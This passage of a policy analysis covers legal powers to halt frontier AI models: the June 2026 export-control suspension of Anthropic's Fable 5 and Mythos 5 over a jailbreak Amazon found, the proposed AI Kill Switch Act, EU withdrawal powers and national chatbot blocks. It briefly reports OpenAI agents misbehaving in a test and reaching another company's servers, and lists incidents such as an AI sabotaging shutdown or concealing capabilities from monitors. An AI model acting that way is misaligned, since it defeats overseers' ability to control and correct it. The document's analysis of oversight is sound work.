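No US law on AI lets an official order a running model to stop, as Perez points out. In June 2026, the Commerce Department instead used an export-control directive to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

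Export controls normally keep goods, software or technical knowledge from leaving the country. They also apply inside the United States under the "deemed export" rule, which treats an engineer in California who shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague as exporting it to the colleague's country. The directive likewise covered foreign nationals on US soil, including those employed by Anthropic.

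If a US company's software, such as a sales tool, calls a restricted model in the background and foreign employees use that software, the company may be responsible for an export of its own. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search their systems for such connections, including alternate model names and fallback rules, and to check whether their suppliers were still sending requests to the suspended models.

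Using a hosted model may not be an export, because the weights stay in the data center and only answers leave it. In older guidance on cloud computing, the Commerce Department said that customers who use software on a provider's server generally don't receive an export of it, because they never get a copy. An answer could contain controlled technical data, such as the design of a weapon part, but that would justify controlling those answers rather than all access to the model. The government could reply that a model skilled at finding software flaws helps its user as much as a controlled hacking tool would.

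Outsiders can't tell which argument the government relied on because, as Perez notes, it neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually challenge federal agencies. A developer could still argue that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but such cases are harder to win.

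Nationality is also a strange criterion for dealing with a jailbreak, since American criminals can use one as easily as foreign criminals. The directive stopped both only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users' nationalities. Greenberg Traurig now advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. If developers adopt them, the next such order will stop far fewer people.

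Other US powers work more slowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can require a company to delete a model it built by breaking the law. In 2021 it gave Everalbum, a photo-storage company, 90 days to delete facial-recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the FTC had to rely on the company's sworn statement of compliance, because an outsider can hardly confirm that no copy of the weights survives.

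### What Executive Order 14,409 authorizes

President Trump signed Executive Order 14,409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), ten days before the directive. The order instructs several agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Participating developers can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

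The order does not let any official halt a model, before or after release. Section 3, which sets up the framework, states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. But Section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, so the order didn't prevent the Commerce Department from using export controls later that month.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the voluntary framework will have gaps if major developers decline to join or the review is too short to find the risks. It suggests that Congress compare this approach with the government's treatment of Anthropic.

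A voluntary arrangement can still strongly influence a company. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed its release of GPT-5.6 in June at the government's request, under protest. OpenAI had no legal duty to agree, but a company has good reason to take a request seriously if it knows the government could find another legal power to compel it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill on July 23, 2026, that would create a dedicated power. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The secretary would act through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. An order could require a company to:

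- stop inference;
- end all user access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

Companies would have to maintain the technical means to do all four. The bill covers a company that operates an AI system, or a product containing one, and offers it to others. The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to train, and the company must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill could cover AWS for a model it runs on Bedrock, or a large distributor. It would not cover an electricity company or an ordinary data-center landlord.

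California legislators had tried to go further with SB 1047, which would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to carry out a shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

#### When the secretary could act

The secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
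- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from monitoring or shutdown controls;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Incidents during structured testing don't count under the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test, with an unreleased OpenAI model. A lawyer could argue that the agents left the test once they were on another company's servers, but the bill doesn't define when a test ends. It is also unclear whether the bill covers a demonstrated jailbreak that has not yet caused harm, which was the government's reason for suspending Fable 5.

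The list is otherwise very broad. Its clauses on concealment and loss of control set no minimum level of damage, although the sponsors' announcement, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a law for systems that can cause catastrophic harm. If an agent hid a trivial mistake from a monitoring tool, the secretary could technically declare a covered incident. The order would still have to be proportionate, so it could not close a whole service over that mistake.

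The revenue test may exclude new models, where the risk is greatest. If the test applies to each model separately, the law would not cover a model released in June until at least the following January, because the model earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The bill tells the department to update the definitions by rule, so the department could close this gap.

#### Appeals and penalties

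A company that received an order would have to carry it out "as soon as practicable", preserve the weights and usage records, notify affected users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check this, by audit or inspection if necessary.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would remain in effect. If the secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court's decision, no date on which an order expires, and no conditions for restoring the model.

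A company that defies an emergency order could be fined $20 million a day. If it earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, the fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue. A company that earns $20 billion a year makes about $55 million a day, so it could pay the fine and still take in more than it would by complying. Against the largest developers, the government's power to seek a court order would matter more than the fine.

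The bill penalizes companies for breaking its requirements. It does not make developers legally responsible for harm their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* reported that it would.

#### Prospects

As of November 26, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also backs a shutdown requirement, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

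That may be easier in the new Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities in both chambers and that over half of voters in one exit poll gave heavy weight to AI and data centers. But the president can veto any bill, and Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain under divided government.

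### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Commission, the EU's executive, can already request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model limit where the model is offered, take it off the market or recall it, under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. A general-purpose model is one like GPT or Claude that can do many different tasks, and its provider is normally its developer. But a provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

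The Commission's AI Office would normally work up to such a request in stages:

1. It asks the provider for documents and information, as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 91* describes.
2. If those aren't enough, it evaluates the model. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*, it can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model through its programming interface, or even to source code.
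3. It may open a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer safety commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case.
4. If the problem remains, the Commission requests measures under Article 93.

The Commission may be able to act faster by ordering a model's withdrawal or recall. Article 93 requires a completed evaluation before the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one that could cause large-scale harm, but it sets no such condition for withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably challenge an order that lacked good technical evidence, and EU courts would ask whether a milder measure would have worked.

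A Commission order under Article 93 would go to the developer, even where someone else runs the model. If the Commission told Anthropic to withdraw Claude from the EU, Anthropic would have to ask AWS to remove it from Bedrock's European regions. Recalling copies from a customer's isolated machines would be harder still. The article sets no deadline for withdrawal or recall.

#### Use since August 2026

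The Commission could enforce these rules from August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first information requests later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29. One group of requests dealt with safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

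On September 11, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that developers needed to get their models under control. He added that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had announced no such order.

Staffing and politics may both be reasons for caution. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). President Trump threatened retaliation after the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*), and forcing a leading American model off the European market would probably provoke a stronger reaction.

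National regulators can't use Article 93. They supervise most other AI systems in their own countries, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until then, a national regulator that wants to act quickly is more likely to use another law, as Italy's did with ChatGPT.

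### Shutdown powers in South Korea and Britain

Since 2020, Article 60 of South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization has allowed the head of any central government agency to require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Recipients of the order must comply unless they have a good reason not to.

Under the law, the science minister can recommend that companies build a shutdown function but can't require it, so an agency could order a company to use one it doesn't have. Perez doubts that the shutdown power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across the whole central government and has no dedicated organization behind it. South Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement the shutdown. It lets the minister order a company to end a violation,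 but only after an investigation.

Britain had no AI statute as of July 2026. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would bring data centers under cybersecurity regulation and let a minister direct regulated companies to act against a threat to national security. A minister might be able to use that power to make a data center disconnect a dangerous tenant. However, the bill is meant to protect computer networks, and a data-center operator would have trouble singling out one model.

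### How well national blocks work

A country can block a model for its own residents while the model keeps running elsewhere. Courts occasionally issue orders that also apply abroad. In 2017, for example, Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order to Google over search results. In the main chatbot cases, regulators have limited their orders to their own territory.

| Block | Who carried it out | How long it lasted | What still worked |
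|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | OpenAI | 28 days | VPNs; other products using OpenAI's models |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | DeepSeek and the app stores | No announced end | Reportedly the website |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | DeepSeek and the app stores | 72 days | The website and installed apps |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | Internet providers | 22 days | VPNs; reportedly Grok inside X |
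| Grok in Malaysia, 2026 | Internet providers | 12 days | VPNs; reportedly Grok inside X |

#### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It cited a data leak, the lack of age checks and doubts about the legal basis for training on personal data. OpenAI couldn't offer ChatGPT in Italy without processing users' data, so it blocked access there within about a day. It restored access on April 28 after adding privacy notices, an opt-out and an age check.

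This was the most thorough of the five blocks because OpenAI controlled the service, but it covered only one route to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used GPT-4, stayed available. An Italian programmer launched a substitute called PizzaGPT that reached OpenAI's models through the programming interface. Other people used VPNs to route their traffic through another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italy with other countries and found that the ban increased the use of tools for evading blocks.

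The same authority had less success with DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. On January 28, 2025, it asked the company about its use of personal data, and the next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. On January 30, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, but the website reportedly remained reachable. In June, Italy's competition authority began investigating whether DeepSeek gave users enough warning about false answers, which suggests DeepSeek still had users in Italy.

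DeepSeek cooperated with South Korea's privacy regulator and suspended new downloads of its app on February 15, 2025. The app returned to the stores on April 28. During the suspension, people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. The regulator could only advise users not to enter personal information. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its R1 model, so other companies in both countries could keep running it on their own machines.

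#### Grok

Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, 2026, and Malaysia followed a day later. People had been using xAI's chatbot to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Internet providers enforced the blocks, typically by refusing to translate Grok's web address into the numerical address of its servers. Users can get around this in a minute or two by choosing a different look-up service in their phone's settings. Grok is also part of the social network X, where people in both countries could reportedly still use it.

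Malaysia and Indonesia objected mainly to image generation, but their internet providers had no practical way to block only that feature. X could block it separately, and within days it restricted the editing of pictures of real people. Malaysia lifted its block on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, after X promised further safeguards.

All five blocks were weak at stopping determined users. They worked better as pressure on the companies, since four of the five ended after the company agreed to changes. A national block is therefore a reasonable response to poor privacy practices or a faulty feature. It would do little against someone using a model to attack computer networks, who would almost certainly know how to use a VPN.

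### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez's *The Law of Stop* is the largest attempt so far to measure who halts harmful AI. He drew 1,480 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses, and used 80 of them to develop his method. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex independently classified the other 1,400 using the same instructions. Each recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, and whether a stop had been possible. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had set beforehand and decided the hard cases himself.

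AI was central in 1,213 of the incidents. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, and something did in the remaining 241:

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer's withdrawal | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency or executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic technical cutoff | 32 | 13% |

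Agencies and courts accounted for 99 stops, or 41% of the total. In 2021, for example, California suspended a driverless-car company's testing permit, and in 2022 a Brazilian court issued an order against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro. Automatic cutoffs, the closest thing to a literal kill switch, were the rarest type of stop.

Perez concludes that the law is usually a bigger obstacle than the technology. In 340 of the 972 incidents where no one stopped the system, he found that someone could have. In another 506, the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, the technology didn't exist yet.

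#### How far to trust the numbers

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one coding rule, which classifies harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap. Perez chose this rule because he thought victims mainly lacked a legal remedy that worked across borders. But he also recorded that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, and a reader who gives that more weight would move many of these cases to the technical column.

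In 80% of incidents, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez also checked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed, and changed five. The count of stops is therefore more reliable than the explanation of why the others failed.

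Few of the incidents resemble the misuse or escape of a frontier model. The database goes back to 2003 and includes cars, security robots and airliner software. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. In 35 of those, a way to stop the system was possible but missing, and in 30 of the 35 the missing element was technical. Only six of the 30 involved software agents. Six cases are too few to conclude much about agents like OpenAI's, and the little evidence there is goes against the general finding that law is the main obstacle.

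#### Seven laws out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, South Korea's two framework acts and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU act, the older South Korean act and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a system in operation. None of the forty covers a model's servers, chips or power supply.

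The total of forty includes thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots. Counting those as one law would make the result seven out of 28, or a quarter. Perez also leaves out laws that aren't specifically about AI, including those behind the June directive and the national blocks. Governments therefore have more power to halt a model than his survey suggests, although they have to adapt these more general laws to do it.

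### The case for a standing emergency power

The best argument for a dedicated law is that the government has to improvise without one. In June 2026, it had to describe a concern about a jailbreak as a problem of nationality. A dedicated emergency power could let officials order the halt they wanted, and require companies to prepare for it and preserve the evidence. Perez would extend the power to infrastructure, so that officials could act even when a developer had lost control of its own software.

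Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would instead leave the decision to the companies, and argues that no government should control a kill switch. Companies know their models best and can act fastest. But OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving on June 27 and let the test continue. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a popular model running.

Officials can also be wrong. They usually depend on the developer for evidence, and in an emergency they may have to act on a few examples from one source. The right standard of proof depends on how long the halt will last. Suppose that halting a widely used model costs its customers $50 million a day, and that the halt might prevent $10 billion in damage. A one-day halt is worth its cost if the chance that it prevents the damage is above

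50 million / 10 billion = 0.5%

A 30-day halt costs $1.5 billion, so the chance would have to be above 15%. Weak evidence can justify a short halt to investigate, but a long one needs much stronger evidence. If officials ordered one-day halts at around the 0.5% threshold, about 199 of every 200 would be unnecessary. Companies and the public would soon stop taking the orders seriously, so the threshold should in practice be higher than the calculated one.

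Abuse is a more serious worry than error. In August 2026, Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in the dispute over military use of Claude. The ruling shows that an administration might punish an AI company for its opinions, though it didn't concern the June directive and doesn't show that the directive was retaliation. An official who can shut down a company's main product might not need to do so, because a private threat could be enough.

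The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection by requiring the secretary to find a specific kind of incident before issuing an order and to report each order to Congress. Its appeals process is much weaker, because the first appeal goes to the official who issued the order, who can reject it by doing nothing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but it wants a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

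Congress could make every emergency order expire after a few days unless a judge extends it. The secretary could still act at once on incomplete evidence. To keep the model offline longer, the government would have to bring the judge better evidence, disclose it to the company and explain what repair would end the halt.

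## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, step by step

The June 2026 suspension began with a letter to Anthropic and spread to the cloud hosts, gateways and coding tools that sold its models. Anthropic, several of those companies and an outside programmer recorded times for what happened, so much of the halt can be traced to the minute. Accounts conflict about the private talks that led to the suspension.

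### From the release to the order

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday, June 9. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

Axios' *They screwed us* reports that the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organization with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the organization was a global telecom company and that Anthropic had removed its access without needing the threat.

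On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon's researchers had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon gave officials a report on it that evening. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The government may have prompted Amazon's research. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Politico source's claim that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon would say only that governments often seek its advice on security risks.

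Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, also ran Fable 5 on Bedrock, so it had the technical means to stop the model there on Thursday night. It apparently left the model running until Anthropic asked Amazon to stop it. Stopping the model only on Bedrock would have achieved little, because anyone could have used the same bypass on Anthropic's own service.

Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. An administration official said the government had already spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei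 had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

The two versions may be compatible. Amodei could have spent the morning arguing that the bypass was narrow, as Politico reported, and first heard the bypass called a national security threat at 1 p.m. But if the deadline really was 90 minutes, Sacks's choice between fixing and withdrawing the model was not much of a choice, because a company can hardly retrain and test a classifier in that time, though it can remove a model.

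The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. with both models still available. The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Why everyone lost access

The directive was an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export license, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it. The letter required Anthropic to apply for a license before making the Mythos or Fable models available outside the United States, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Lutnick cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence,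 but he didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic could have blocked users abroad by their internet addresses, but a French citizen working in Chicago would still have had access. A billing address or a payment card doesn't reveal citizenship either. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users, including Americans.

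The lack of notice mattered as much as the nationality rule. With a week or two of warning, Anthropic might have kept the models running for organizations that could vouch for their staff. The order also barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using the models, which many of them needed for their work.

Anthropic's other models stayed available because the letter named only the Mythos and Fable models. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats, because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. Anthropic could direct customers to Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest of its range.

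### Timing the cut-off

The best measurement of the halt is a log published in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026), a blog post that takes its title from Anthropic's statement. Willison, a programmer, wanted to see when the halt would reach him, so he ran a script that sent Fable 5 the word "hi" about once a minute.

| Time on June 12 (ET) | Event |
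|---|---|
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes, by an Anthropic source's account |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written directive |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:01 p.m. | Willison still has Fable 5 in the Claude app and Claude Code |
| 9:26 p.m. | AWS announces that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access |
| 9:57 p.m. | Willison's script gets its last answer |
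| 9:59 p.m. | The script gets an error |
| 10:03 p.m. | Anthropic reports elevated errors on Opus 4.8 |

The error came about 4 hours and 38 minutes after the directive and nearly nine hours after the reported call. This timing comes from one account on Anthropic's API. Other customers may have lost access earlier or later, especially if Anthropic removed the model in stages. However, Axios also reported that users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m.

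Besides technical work, the 4 hours and 38 minutes include the time Anthropic took to read the letter and decide how to comply. Its leaders were still talking to officials after they learned that the controls were coming. Anthropic must have made the decision by 8:50 p.m., when it posted the status notice copied in Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), so carrying it out took at least 69 minutes for Willison's account.

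The notice was also premature. According to its heading, Anthropic had suspended access, but Willison kept getting answers for another hour. An official checking compliance that evening would have learned more by sending the model a request than by reading the status page.

Willison received an error message that Fable 5 was unavailable and that he should use Opus 4.8. Four minutes later, Opus 4.8 began to produce errors, according to the incident list of IsDown (2026), a site that tracks service failures. IsDown's *Elevated errors on Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) lists the duration as 12 minutes. A surge of users switching from Fable 5 may have caused the errors. But Opus 4.8 also had problems on several other days that month, and Anthropic gave no cause, so the timing could be a coincidence.

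### How the halt reached other companies

Fable 5 was on sale through many other companies by June 12. Their records of the halt are uneven.

| Service | When Fable 5 stopped | What the company acted on | When it returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Probably the evening of June 12 | Anthropic's request | By 2:50 a.m. ET on July 1 |
| Google Cloud | Unknown | Unknown | Soon after the controls ended; exact time unknown |
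| Microsoft Foundry | Unknown | Unknown, but Anthropic ran the model | Soon after the controls ended; exact time unknown |
| GitHub Copilot | June 12, hour unknown | Anthropic's announcement | July 1 |
| Vercel | Unknown | The government's directive, by its own account | July 1 |
| Netlify | By 4:25 a.m. ET on June 13 | Failing requests and Anthropic's suspension | Unknown |
| GitLab | By June 13, hour unknown | Failing requests | Unknown |

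#### Cloud hosts

AWS said in its notice, which Pingoru copied, that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions to help comply with the directive. AWS didn't mention receiving an order itself. This fits the division of control on Bedrock. AWS posted the notice at 9:26 p.m. but didn't say when requests began to fail, so access through Bedrock may have ended before or after Willison's account lost it.

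Google left much less of a record. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list Fable 5's arrival on June 9 but not its suspension or return, although Google announces planned retirements in the same notes. Anthropic probably asked Google to stop the model, as it asked AWS, but the notes contain no evidence either way.

Anthropic didn't need Microsoft's help to stop Fable 5 in Foundry, and Microsoft doesn't appear to have published when the model stopped there. The dispute did not stop Microsoft from selling Anthropic's other models. Microsoft made Claude in Foundry generally available on June 29, while both suspended models were still restricted, as Virtualization Review's *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry* (2026) noted.

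#### Distributors

GitHub dated its suspension to June 12 and attributed it to Anthropic's announcement. Vercel, a web-hosting company that runs an AI gateway, told customers in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it was complying with the government's directive. Vercel probably meant the letter to Anthropic, since no separate order to Vercel is known. But the export rules may also apply to distributors, so Vercel could have had its own reason to comply.

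The web host Netlify reported at 4:25 a.m. on June 13, more than six hours after Willison's cut-off, that Fable 5 requests through its gateway were failing because Anthropic had suspended the model. According to Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026), Netlify marked the incident resolved on June 15. This meant only that Netlify had closed the notice. Fable 5 was still unavailable everywhere and did not return for more than two weeks.

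GitLab, which makes software for programming teams, had left Fable 5 in its AI chat menu. Everyone who picked it got an error, which raised error rates across GitLab's AI services. GitLab's engineers then removed the model from the product, according to the company's incident report, *Duo* (2026). Users had to choose another model manually.

The slow reactions at Netlify and GitLab probably didn't give anyone extra use of Fable 5. Both companies were forwarding requests to a model that had already stopped, so the delay only caused more errors.

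### From suspension to return

Senior technical staff from Anthropic traveled to Washington that weekend. The Commerce Department planned to meet on Monday, June 15, with three of them: Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini.

Anthropic's account contradicts web pages that say Fable 5 returned on June 18. So does a letter that four members of Congress from both parties sent Lutnick that day. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) refers to the model's "continued unavailability" and asks what evidence the department had, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the fault first, who could restore access, and by what criteria.

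#### Mythos 5 first

The Commerce Department first eased the restrictions on June 26, for Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), a second letter from Lutnick said Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Restrictions on Fable 5 didn't change. Anthropic then began restoring Mythos 5 for the listed organizations, all of which were in the United States.

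The government's complaint was that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had fewer. Mythos 5 still returned first because it had few customers, and officials could approve them by name. Once an organization was on the list, the nationality of its staff no longer mattered. Fable 5 was meant for the general public, so officials couldn't use such a list, and its return depended on better safeguards.

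Lutnick kept the power to change the list at any time and to adjust the license requirements if circumstances changed. An organization that rebuilt its work around Mythos 5 could therefore lose access to the model again without having done anything wrong.

#### Fable 5 on July 1

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30. The next day Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide in its apps, its API, Claude Code, and Cowork (its tool for office work). The public had had the model for three days before losing it for a little over 18 days, counting from Willison's cut-off.

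Anthropic had promised to re-enable the cloud hosts as quickly as possible, and Bedrock was early. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026), by a Japanese company that resells Claude, records a successful request at 2:50 a.m. ET on July 1. The tester found the model listed in five regions, up from two before the halt. The return was patchy, though:

- A route that sends requests between US regions worked.
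- A global route failed from both Virginia and Tokyo, with different errors.
- Another Bedrock endpoint, called Mantle, didn't recognize the model in any of the five regions.

The tester hadn't tried Mantle before the suspension, so that failure may have been unrelated to the halt. Amazon also announced, without a date, that customers could use Fable 5 on both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS.

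Vercel restored the model on July 1. GitHub restored it in Copilot the same day, according to its social-media post, as copied on TraeAI (2026). The best available source for Google Cloud and Foundry is *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, which reports only that the cloud hosts followed soon after Anthropic.

Mythos 5 remained a partial exception. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about giving it to more Glasswing partners in the United States and abroad. Anthropic did this even though it no longer needed a license, so the government seems to have kept some informal say over who got the model.

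### What Anthropic changed

Fable 5 came back as the same model with a new classifier in front of it. Anthropic worked with the government to train the classifier to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how well it will block new techniques.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This limits the fix, because Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software flaws as Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Someone who repeats Amazon's requests may therefore get much the same answers from Opus 4.8, unless its own safeguards block the requests. The new classifier is more useful on harder targets, where Fable 5 might find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss.

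The tradeoff was more false alarms during ordinary coding and debugging. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse. More frequent diversions to Opus 4.8 could partly explain the complaints, though nobody has shown that they do.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to the safeguards that go with them, so that they can test both before release;
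- to investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them, and share the repaired safeguards for testing;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear which of these were conditions of the return. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick mentioned "significant progress", adequate safeguards, and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases, but didn't elaborate. Anthropic presents its promises as a continuation of earlier cooperation. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that developers now knew the bureau had tools to limit their models if they didn't follow the voluntary process, S&P Global (2026) reported.

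#### A scale for jailbreaks

Part of the trouble in June was that Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposes four scores:

1. How much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
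4. How easily someone could find or obtain it.

Amazon's technique would probably have scored low on some measures and high on others. Anthropic's tests suggest a low score for added capability, and Anthropic called the technique narrow. But Anthropic also described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which takes little skill and is easy to discover. Until the companies settle how to combine the four scores, officials and developers could use the same scale and still disagree about a case like this one.

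Anthropic promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one already being used to disrupt power grids. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock and has invited outside researchers to submit jailbreaks of Fable 5. These steps address the government's complaint about June more directly than the classifier does, because officials objected to Anthropic's response as well as to the fault itself.

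### Whether the halt was warranted

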